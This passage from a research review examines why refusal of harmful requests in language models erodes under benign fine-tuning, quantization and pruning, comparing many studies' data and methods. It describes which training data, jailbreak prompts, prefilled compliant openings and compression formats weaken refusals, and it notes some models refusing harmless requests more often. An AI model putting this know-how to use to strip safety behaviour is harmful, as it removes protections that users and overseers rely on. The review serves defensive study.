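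### A small dataset against a very large one

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility of safety training to the size of the safety dataset. They treat a language model as a compression program. A token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the better the model predicts a dataset, the fewer bits are needed to store it.

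Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller safety data and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, their theorem is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As new data comes in, compression of the safety data should change about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

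Suppose pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and safety training 10 million, so that k is 100,000. If the constant factor is 1 and fine-tuning lengthens the encoding of the pretraining text by 0.00001 bits per token, it lengthens the encoding of the safety text by 1 bit per token. The model then gives each safety token, on average, about half its former probability.

The theorem only weakly supports this picture. It describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, each weighted by its size, whereas in practice safety training comes after pretraining and fine-tuning comes last. The constant factor depends on an assumed statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues list this assumption as the theory's main limitation. They also define γ as a constant minus the code length, so a rise in γ means better compression, but they interpret it as worse compression. Taken literally, the theorem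 implies that new data improves the model's fit to both old datasets.

The effect in the theorem comes entirely from averaging the datasets in proportion to their volume. The model's size doesn't appear in it, although the paper compares the datasets to a city and villages competing for resources, which suggests a shortage of capacity.

Their experiments don't depend on the proof. In one, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though on safety data the difference was sometimes tiny (0.242 against 0.244 in one case).

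In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The same happened when they taught models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order. This suggests the effect isn't specific to safety. The fall was also faster in checkpoints with more pretraining, as the theory predicts. The second round of training taught the opposite of the first, so these experiments don't show whether training on harmless data would have the same effect.

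Models with more safe training data lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the theorem, in which more safety data makes k smaller and so should make safety more durable. Ji and colleagues explain that these models had moved further from their pretrained behaviour and so had further to revert.

But a pull towards pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues found that models whose behaviour had returned to its starting level still gave their earlier fine-tuning data a higher probability than the base model did. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples, and attributes most of the reversion to examples whose answers differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions. If that is right, the content of the new data matters as well as its volume.

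### Safety data that resembles later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety training lasts longer when its data has little in common with the data used in later training. They argue that similar datasets activate the same parts of the network, so later training changes the weights that safety depends on.

Meta hasn't published its safety data, so the researchers built their own version of a Llama 2 chat model. They trained the pretrained model on 52,000 ordinary conversations, mixed with refusals taken from a pool of 7,774 harmful requests. To choose the refusals, they ran each example through a model without safety training and recorded the model's final activation. They ranked the examples by the cosine similarity of these activations to those for a later task's data, and built separate models with the most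 similar, the least similar or randomly chosen examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer after each model was fine-tuned on the later task.

| Later task | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
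| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 5,000 | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1,000 | 76.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

The largest gap here between the most and least similar examples is 7.3 percentage points. The headline figure of 10.33 points comes from a larger Llama model trained on SAMSum and from this model trained on Alpaca with some safety examples mixed in. Some other models had even larger gaps, up to 20 points in Gemma-2-2B after training on SAMSum.

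Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have used about 300 requests, so chance could produce a gap of several points between two models. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the least similar examples gave the safer result in 35 of 36 comparisons across five models and four later tasks, leaving out runs with added defences. However, these comparisons aren't independent, and in most models other than Llama-2-7B the low-similarity versions were already safer before the later training. The least similar examples also varied more in their similarity to the task, so some of the benefit may come from variety.

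Similarity among examples in the later dataset can matter too. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca examples by their activations and picked 100 from a group of requests for lists, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on them raised the share of unsafe answers to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 Alpaca examples chosen because they resembled harmful data.

### Telling the explanations apart

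The volume of new data does not by itself explain how much refusal weakens. Cao and colleagues found that 1,600 Alpaca examples usually weakened refusal, while 1,600 mathematics problems seldom did. The warm-up result also points to factors other than volume, because only the size of the early steps differed. Studies also disagree about the benefit of more safety data. Hsiung and colleagues found that, after training on 100 harmful examples, models with more safety data were safer than those with less, but Ji and colleagues found the reverse.

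A fixed refusal that comes after a harmful opening should last longer than an ordinary fixed refusal if depth makes refusals durable, but fade just as fast if repeated wording makes them easy to overwrite. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of refusal, and the table gives the rates of harmful responses before and after the Alpaca training.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Fixed, deepened | Natural answers | Natural, deepened |
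|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 65% → 76% | 29% → 59% | 37% → 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 16% → 85% | 11% → 70% | 15% → 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 77% → 82% | 35% → 61% | 64% → 79% |

Natural wording helped in every model. Deepening the training made little difference to fixed refusals and made natural answers less safe. Mistral gives the fairest comparison, because its deepened fixed refusals worked better at first but still faded. In Llama, the deepened training failed from the start, so there was little safety to lose. Qi and colleagues may have got better results because they started from a model that already refused reliably.

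Naturalness and similarity also seem to require opposite remedies. Natural answers make safety data more like ordinary text, while Hsiung and colleagues' results favour safety data that differs from the text the model is trained on next. Both remedies could be right if the answers should be probable for the model but the requests should differ from those in the later task. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity over the request and answer together, so their results can't show which of the two matters.

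One experiment could separate all four explanations. Researchers would give copies of one pretrained model different safety training, independently varying the wording, depth, number of examples and similarity to a later task. They would keep the answers equally long and train the copies until all of them refused equally often. Every copy would then get the same further training, once on everyday instructions and once on mathematics.

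If wording matters most, the copies trained on varied refusals should keep refusing longest after both tasks. If the deepened copies do, that would favour the second explanation, and if the copies with more examples do, that would favour the third. If similarity matters most, the ranking of the copies should change with the task, since the safety data least like everyday instructions may not be the data least like mathematics. One more copy could learn to answer every question about birds with the same harmless sentence, so that refusals can be compared with a habit unrelated to safety.

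## Whether safety degrades before other behaviours

Repetitive answers, shallow training and small datasets could weaken any behaviour, so we can't infer from them whether refusals fade sooner than other behaviours. Few researchers have tracked safety and other behaviours through the same training, and their results differ. "Sooner" could mean that safety fails earlier in training or that it has declined more by the end. Most studies measure only the decline at the end.

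### Nine pairs of tasks in both orders

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, ran an early direct test. They trained the pretrained Llama 2 7B on an ordinary task and then a safety task, and trained another copy on the same two tasks in reverse order. They did this for every pairing of three ordinary tasks with three safety tasks:

- ARC (ordinary) consists of school science questions with four possible answers.
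- CommonsenseQA (ordinary) consists of common-sense questions with five possible answers.
- CommonsenseQA 2.0 (ordinary) consists of harder common-sense questions with yes or no answers.
- ToxiGenQA (safety) asks whether a statement about a social group is toxic.
- BBQ (safety) asks questions that invite stereotyped answers, with three options.
- SaFeRDialogues (safety) asks for a graceful reply after someone has objected to an offensive remark. A classifier checks the replies for toxicity.

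Each round of training lasted 100 steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The table shows how much accuracy on the first task fell when the model trained on the second. The "points" columns give this drop in percentage points, and the "share" columns, calculated from the same results, give it as a share of the model's advantage over guessing.

| Pair of tasks | Ordinary task, points | Safety task, points | Ordinary task, share | Safety task, share |
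|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC and ToxiGenQA | 0.1 | 6.9 | 0% | 17% |
| ARC and BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 | 2% | 67% |
| ARC and SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1% | n/a |
| CommonsenseQA and ToxiGenQA | −0.1 | 4.0 | 0% | 10% |
| CommonsenseQA and BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 | 34% | 72% |
| CommonsenseQA and SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0% | n/a |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 and ToxiGenQA | 9.3 | 38.1 | 84% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 and BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 | 67% | 21% |
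| CommonsenseQA 2.0 and SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 | −9% | n/a |

The safety task lost more points in all nine pairs, between 0.8 and 46.9, while the ordinary tasks lost at most 16.9 and sometimes improved slightly.

Ung and colleagues suggest that safety training left the model in sharper minima, where the same change in the weights raises the loss more. For each task, they estimated the largest curvature of the loss from 50 training examples. It was markedly higher for ToxiGenQA and BBQ than for the ordinary tasks, and differences in curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting across the six tasks. SaFeRDialogues is also a safety task, but it had low curvature and the model forgot little of it. This suggests that the sharpness of the minimum matters more than whether the task concerns safety, though six tasks are too few to be sure.

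### Other explanations for the nine results

The safety tasks had further to fall. BBQ started at 98% accuracy and guessing scores 33%, so the model could lose 65 points before it was only guessing. CommonsenseQA 2.0 started at 61% and guessing scores 50%, which left only 11 points to lose. The share columns correct for this:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

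The score on CommonsenseQA 2.0 was 11 points above guessing and fell by 7.4 of them, or 67%, after training on BBQ. The score on BBQ was 65 points above guessing and fell by 13.5 of them, or 21%, after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0. Correcting for guessing therefore reverses the result for this pair, but the safety task still lost more in the other five pairs where the calculation is possible. The calculation isn't possible for SaFeRDialogues, which has no score for guessing.

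Reversing the order also changes both the task that may be forgotten and the task that causes the forgetting. ARC performance might survive BBQ training because science knowledge is robust, or because BBQ training disrupts earlier learning less. A cleaner design would train a model on both an ordinary task and a safety task, then train it on a third task and compare how much of the first two it retained.

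BBQ scores may have fallen so far because training on ARC and CommonsenseQA discouraged the model from choosing "can't answer". That is the correct choice for half of BBQ's training questions, which give too little information to answer. ARC and CommonsenseQA use the same lettered format as BBQ, but their questions always have a definite answer. A model that answered every clear question correctly and every unclear one wrongly would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each. The BBQ score was 55% after training on ARC and 51% after CommonsenseQA. It was still 84% after CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has a different format.

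Ung and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they observed that the model generally did much worse on the unclear questions. They found that a third round of training with only 5% of the original safety data, or about 110 BBQ examples, nearly restored performance. That fits the loss of a habit better than the loss of knowledge. Choosing "can't answer" is also the closest behaviour in their study to a refusal.

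None of the nine pairs tests refusal of harmful requests. The researchers started from a pretrained model because a chat model's refusals could have interfered with the measurements. Judging whether a sentence is toxic is closer to recognising harm than to refusing a request, and Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned chat models still recognised harmful requests they had stopped refusing.

### Uneven losses within a safety test

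A safety behaviour can also degrade more for some social groups than the average shows. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the drop in performance for one group minus the drop over the whole test. When the model trained on ToxiGenQA and then on CommonsenseQA 2.0, its accuracy fell by 38 points overall and by about 48 points on statements about Muslims, a biased forgetting of 10 points. In the other five training sequences they broke down by group, the largest biased forgetting ranged from 2 to 7 points.

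Some group will always come out worst, even by chance, so the size of the largest gap is weaker evidence than the consistency of the ranking. Safety degraded most for statements about Muslims after fine-tuning on each of the three ordinary tasks, and statements about Jewish and Native American people were always among the five worst affected of the 13 groups. On BBQ, questions about age and disability were consistently among the worst affected. A model could therefore pass an overall safety test after fine-tuning and still have lost much of its protection for particular groups.

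### Refusal among many other behaviours

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison using seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained the models further on legal or medical material mixed with general data, using either instruction tuning or direct preference optimisation. They then measured a wide range of behaviours with 28 existing benchmarks and expressed each result as a percentage change from the original model.

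Refusal was among the less stable behaviours under preference training, but it was not the least stable. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models, while the Llama models' reasoning scores fell by only 1.2%. Performance in languages other than English fell by about 9% in the model families where it declined, and answers became up to 6.7% shorter.

Instruction tuning did more damage. The table gives average changes for each family after training on legal data.

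| Behaviour | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the main points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following detailed instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Thede and colleagues report that instruction tuning reduced multilingual performance by up to 29.4%, with the largest drop in the Llama models, and reduced scores for knowledge and skills by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma. Their discussion of instruction tuning doesn't include a matching figure for refusals of harmful requests. We need that comparison most, because Qi and colleagues also used instruction data when they first reported the problem. The available figures do show that ordinary behaviours can change drastically under instruction tuning.

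A shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, and Thede and colleagues warn against treating every change as damage. Length and formatting are still useful comparisons for refusal, because they are also default behaviours that later training shapes. When the researchers replaced the legal data with general instructions, refusals of harmful requests declined further, while some other behaviours held up better. Which behaviours degrade most therefore depends partly on the new data.

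Models can also refuse more in one setting and less in another. In one test, researchers cut off the end of a long prompt, removing the question, and checked whether the model still tried to respond helpfully. After instruction tuning, the models refused more often, so the share of helpful attempts fell by 17.5% in Llama and 54.9% in Gemma. A general loss of the ability to refuse can't explain this increase in refusals.

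### Cases in which ordinary abilities went first

Some experiments contradict the idea that safety always degrades first. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two orders of training. One set of models learned first to refuse harmful requests and then to decline questions they couldn't answer. These models kept refusing harmful requests at a high rate, but their general abilities and factual accuracy dropped substantially. Models trained in the opposite order kept their general abilities and factual accuracy. This is a weak counterexample, because the first set's later training also taught a kind of refusal and may have reinforced the earlier one.

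Vishnubhotla and colleagues tracked safety alongside accuracy on the new task and the coherence of the model's writing, which they measured by how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the text. After multiple-choice training, some models answered harmful requests with single letters. These models had lost the ability to write an ordinary reply, so a loss of refusals can't be measured separately from this broader loss.

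The results are easier to interpret for school mathematics and science questions, where the models learned to write out their reasoning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer from the version of each model that did best on the new task.

| Model | Before | After mathematics | After science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
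| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Most of the changes were small, and the Qwen model that started out least safe became much safer. Across the experiments, unsafe answers generally became more common during the first or second pass through the data and then less common again, while accuracy on the new task kept rising. So a researcher who stopped after one pass could report a loss of safety that further training would partly reverse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why the recovery happens.

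In August 2026, an independent researcher published a small pre-registered experiment that measured which behaviour failed first. In each of three runs, a tiny network learned an ordinary task and a refusal rule, then trained on an unrelated task. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell below 90% within 20 steps, while refusals failed only after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. This is weak evidence about chat models, because the refusal rule was artificial and the network had apparently learned it very thoroughly. The gradient for refusals was about 300 times smaller than for the ordinary task, so the comparison was uneven from the start.

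The experiment does illustrate how a behaviour with a large initial margin can appear stable on a pass-or-fail test while it erodes. The network's preference for refusing over complying shrank steadily, halving within roughly 40 to 150 steps, but it kept refusing until little of that preference was left.

These results don't support a general rule that safety degrades first. They fit better with a narrower claim that default behaviours such as refusal, answer length and formatting change more easily than most knowledge and reasoning, though there are exceptions. Models learn languages mainly in pretraining, yet multilingual performance fell sharply in some of the models Thede and colleagues tested. Guo and colleagues found that long fine-tuning can also damage knowledge. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average drop of 33.2 percentage points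 in general capabilities, which include following instructions and understanding several languages.

### Putting refusal and other abilities on one scale

The choice of scale can determine which behaviour seems to have degraded more. Suppose refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 90%, and accuracy on a knowledge test falls from 50% to 45%. Both scores fall by five points. Relative to their starting values, refusals fall by about 5% and accuracy by 10%, so refusal seems more stable than knowledge. If failures are measured instead, refusal seems far less stable, because harmful compliance doubles from 5% to 10% while wrong answers rise by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their relative scale makes models with high initial scores look more stable.

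The share-lost formula avoids some of these problems, but refusal has no chance-level score to use as the floor. One option, for refusal and other habits learned late in training, is to use the pretrained model's score instead, so that the result measures how much of later training's effect has been lost. If a pretrained model refuses 20% of harmful requests, its chat version refuses 95% and a fine-tuned version refuses 80%, then fine-tuning has removed 15 of the 75 points that the developer's training added, or 20%. If use of a required answer format rose from 10% to 90% and then fell to 50%, half of that gain was lost, so in this invented example the format was more fragile than refusal.

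This scale still can't correct for differences in how strongly the model learned the two behaviours. The comparison is fairer when the model has had similar amounts of training in both and researchers track the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, as well as the answers it gives.

### Different safety tests, different verdicts

Several safety tests are necessary because one may show an improvement where another shows a loss. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, it gave fewer unsafe answers on one set of harmful requests and more on another. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell from the first pass through the data to the fifth, while the share of requests it complied with rose.

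How often a model complies with harmful requests also depends on their form and language. *Multitask-Bench* (2025) finds that models answer between 73% and 92% of harmful prompts when the task is translation or classification, so a test that uses only direct questions would miss much of the problem. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* describes experiments with harmless training data in nine languages. Harmful compliance depended on both the training language and the test language, and rose fourfold in some combinations.

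Tests with images can reveal losses of safety that text-only tests miss. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a Gemma model on harmful, racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, a lightly trained version scored 1 on text prompts and 39 on prompts with images. The training data was deliberately harmful, so this result concerns the reliability of tests rather than the effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

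### Variation between identical training runs

Even a single safety test can give unstable results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated every run with five random seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested 150 saved versions on 440 harmful requests.

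Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase was less consistent. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, although only the random seed differed. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different results, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Given the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model scolded the user in one test and wrote racist abuse in another. Scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before it.

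As a control, Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same Alpaca and Dolly questions. Harmful compliance rose much less than it did with the datasets' original answers, so fine-tuning itself can't account for most of the damage, and the content or style of the original answers must matter. Researchers could use the same control for other behaviours, to separate losses caused by particular data from losses that any further training would cause.

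A rough calculation shows why repeated training runs matter. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues report, results spread over nine points across five runs. If results for different seeds follow a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about four points. With one run for each of two training methods, compliance rates would have to differ by about 11 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. With five runs each, about five points would be enough. The noise is usually smaller than this, but Thede and colleagues repeated their evaluations but not their training runs, and the 7.1% fall in refusals they found for Llama is an average over only two models.

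## What happens when capacity is removed or added

If fine-tuning erodes safety because a model is short of capacity, a smaller model should lose its refusals sooner than a larger one, and lose more of them. Researchers can test this by shrinking a trained model, either by storing its weights less precisely or by deleting some of them. They can also compare models of different sizes or vary how many weights fine-tuning can change. These methods affect the three kinds of capacity differently.

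| Change | Information the weights can store | Directions in each layer | Weights free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise weights | Less | Same | Same |
| Deleted weights | Less | Same | Fewer |
| Larger model | More | Usually more | More |
| More experts (sub-networks, of which each token uses only a few) | More | Same | More |
| Higher LoRA rank | Same | Same | More |

Neither way of shrinking a model reduces the number of directions in a layer, so compression mainly tests whether storage is scarce.

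### Fewer bits per weight

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser grid, which has only 16 values at 4 bits per weight. If the weights in a small group run from −0.08 to 0.07, the grid values are 0.01 apart, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. A common 4-bit format also stores each group's grid, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. In that format, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4.5.

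Morris and colleagues found that models memorise at most about 3.6 bits per weight. By this rough measure, a model that has memorised as much as it can would just fit at four bits per weight, but not at three or two. If refusals are lost because storage runs short, they should survive down to about four bits, and formats with the same number of bits should do similar damage.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of six models and various storage formats, and measured quality by the answers' coherence and similarity to reference texts. In nine combinations, quality improved or fell by no more than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The table shows how many of these nine combinations used each format, and the largest change in refusals that a judge model found for each format.

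| Format | Nominal bits | Models tested | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The first six formats belong to the GGUF family. Within it, refusals hardly changed at four bits or more and changed more at three and two, as the storage estimate predicts. But AWQ and GPTQ also use four bits and did far more damage, so storage alone can't explain the damage. Both methods base their rounding on a sample of text. If that text contains few refusals, the rounding may preserve ordinary writing while weakening refusals, although Kadadekar didn't test this.

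The smallest models lost the most refusal. Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, compared with 23 and 21 for Llama 3.2 3B and 16 and 12 for Mistral 7B. This fits the idea that small models have less capacity to spare. The 1B model's quality score rose by about eight points, so refusal was more fragile than quality in that model. But in Qwen2.5 1.5B, quality collapsed along with safety.

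These results come from a single author, the largest models had about 7 billion parameters, and no human checked the labels. The measures of refusal also sometimes gave conflicting results. The 3-bit case among the nine lost 13.6 points on one measure, but no 3-bit model changed by more than 8.2 points on the judge's labels.

The direction associated with refusal barely moved. Its cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ version that Kadadekar examined. The visible change was in the wording of refusals, which tended to open in more varied ways in models that refused less often. As with benign fine-tuning, a model's behaviour can change while an internal signal persists.

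### Rounding as a disturbance

Quantization removes storage, but it also disturbs nearly every weight. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated the size of the disturbance from its pattern. If W is a weight matrix and Q(W) its rounded version, the rounding error is

E = Q(W) − W

Kaya built copies of the model with weights W + aE, where W is the original weights and E is the change made by rounding them to 4 bits, and stored the copies at 16 bits. With a = 1, the copy behaves like the 4-bit model. With a = −1, every weight moves the same distance in the opposite direction. Other copies used a shuffled version of E or random noise of the same size. If lost precision in itself weakened refusals, all these copies should refuse less often than the original.

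Two of the three small chat models that Kaya tested changed after 4-bit rounding, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests in disguise) before rounding and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5 3B went on to write harmful content for 18.0% of requests before rounding and 24.2% after. Qwen3 4B showed no clear change in either test.

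| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5 3B: harmful answers | Llama 3.2 3B: compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same error with the opposite sign | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Shuffled and random errors, average | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The reversed error's effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but they differ clearly from those of the real error. In Llama, half the real error still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, while barely changing how well the model predicted ordinary text. The change in refusals therefore depended on the particular rounding error rather than on a general loss of precision.

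Storage size was a poor guide here too. Of two formats that both take 5.0 bits per weight, one raised Qwen2.5's harmful answers by 4.1 points, while the other made no clear difference. Results for the same method also varied between studies. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut Llama 3.2 3B's refusals by 23 points, but in Kaya's jailbreak test AWQ left that model's compliance almost unchanged. The two studies used different requests and software, so a result for one compressed copy may not apply to another, even of the same model.

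Larger studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantized models in which Kharinaev and colleagues found no method consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness.

Refusals may still be more exposed to such disturbances than other behaviours. Kaya describes a study of sixteen models in which Wu and colleagues found that quantization narrows the margin between a model's preferred choice and the alternatives, more for some kinds of decision than for others. Razan and Shivam found that the refusals that broke under quantization were those the model had held most weakly beforehand. A weakly held refusal could therefore fail even in a model with plenty of spare capacity.

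### Deleted weights

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. A popular method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.1 with inputs of size 10 scores 1, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call pruning a structural distortion because it removes paths through the network, whereas quantization distorts the numbers along those paths.

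*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares pruning and quantization in LLaVA 1.6 13B, a chat model that reads images and text. It sorts the model's responses to harmful inputs into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text.

| Version | Refused | Complied | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
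| 10% of weights deleted | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| 20% deleted | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| 30% deleted | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
| 50% deleted | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |

Refusals and compliance both fell sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity. The model was losing the ability to write coherent answers of any kind, so the drop in refusals isn't evidence that safety is lost before other abilities. The smaller drop in refusals up to 30% sparsity fits that idea better, since compliance rose by about three points. But the original model already complied with most harmful inputs, so it had few refusals to lose.

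Quantizing weights to 4 bits preserved refusals better than deleting half the weights. A shortage of storage could explain this. If each weight can store 3.6 bits, deleting half the weights leaves room for 1.8 bits per original weight, while a 4-bit weight could still hold all 3.6. But deleting half the weights may simply disturb the network more.

Pruning and quantization also changed the models' features in different ways. Elluru and colleagues compared the features of original and compressed models in the image-processing parts of two other networks. After pruning, 92% to 98% of the features were present in both versions, but many had turned sharply. The average cosine between a feature's old and new directions was 0.10 in one network and 0.47 in the other. After quantization, only 64% and 76% of the features were present in both versions, but they had turned less, with average cosines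 of about 0.7. This rotation can cause errors in later layers even when a network has kept the information, as in the toy models of forgetting. But the image-processing parts don't determine whether a model refuses, so the comparison only suggests what might happen in the rest of the model.

A larger pruning study, *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), measured a behaviour close to refusal. It collected 2.37 million answers from 39 versions of three chat models, using BBQ questions that give too little information to answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". The table shows how often the models chose the stereotyped answer instead, before and after Wanda pruning, and the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

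| Model | Perplexity at 50% sparsity | Stereotyped: original | Stereotyped: 50% sparsity | Stereotyped: 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | +3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5 3.8B | +27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

With half its weights removed, Mistral predicted text almost as well as before but gave nearly twice as many stereotyped answers. Gemma and Phi kept answering "unknown", but their text predictions got noticeably worse. The order in which abilities degrade therefore varies between models, and size doesn't explain the difference, since Phi is the smallest of the three and Mistral failed first. With 70% of their weights removed, all three models gave stereotyped answers about as often as random guessing would (33%), or somewhat more often.

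All these experiments tested models right after compression, before further training could repair the disturbance. Researchers could test whether a pruned model still has enough capacity for its refusals by keeping the deleted weights at zero and retraining the rest on a few safety examples. If the refusals returned without a loss of other abilities, the pruned model had enough capacity. Researchers could then fine-tune the repaired model and an unpruned one on the same ordinary data to see whether the pruned model loses its refusals faster.

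### Larger models

Comparing models trained at different sizes avoids the disturbance that compression causes. The broadest evidence on size concerns knowledge and reasoning. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 publicly available models with the versions they had been trained from, using 12 multiple-choice benchmarks.

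They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and incorrectly afterwards, so that newly learned answers couldn't hide forgotten ones. They then subtracted the share that lucky guesses would explain:

forgetting = F − (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

Here F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, a and b are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, which leaves 13% forgotten.

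Harmon and colleagues found that larger models tended to forget less after instruction tuning, further pretraining on code or mathematics, and brief training in reasoning, though the differences were often slight. After reasoning training on large datasets, neither size nor any other single factor explained the results. They also cite earlier work by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting grew with model size. Some of the forgetting that Harmon and colleagues measured was a failure to answer in the required format. Their benchmarks covered knowledge and reasoning, so the trend may not extend to refusals.

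*CapTrack*, by Thede and colleagues, comes closer to the test we need because it gave models of different sizes the same training and measured refusals. The seven models had 4 billion, 8 to 14 billion, or 70 to 80 billion parameters. The decline in refusals after preference training did not clearly depend on size.

Size did affect some other behaviours in that study. Smaller models lost more accuracy in citing their sources, and it was mostly the small and medium models that began leaving out more of the main points. Capacity may therefore protect some abilities more than others. But training with the same settings may not disturb all the models equally, because a learning rate that suits a small model may be too high or too low for a large one.

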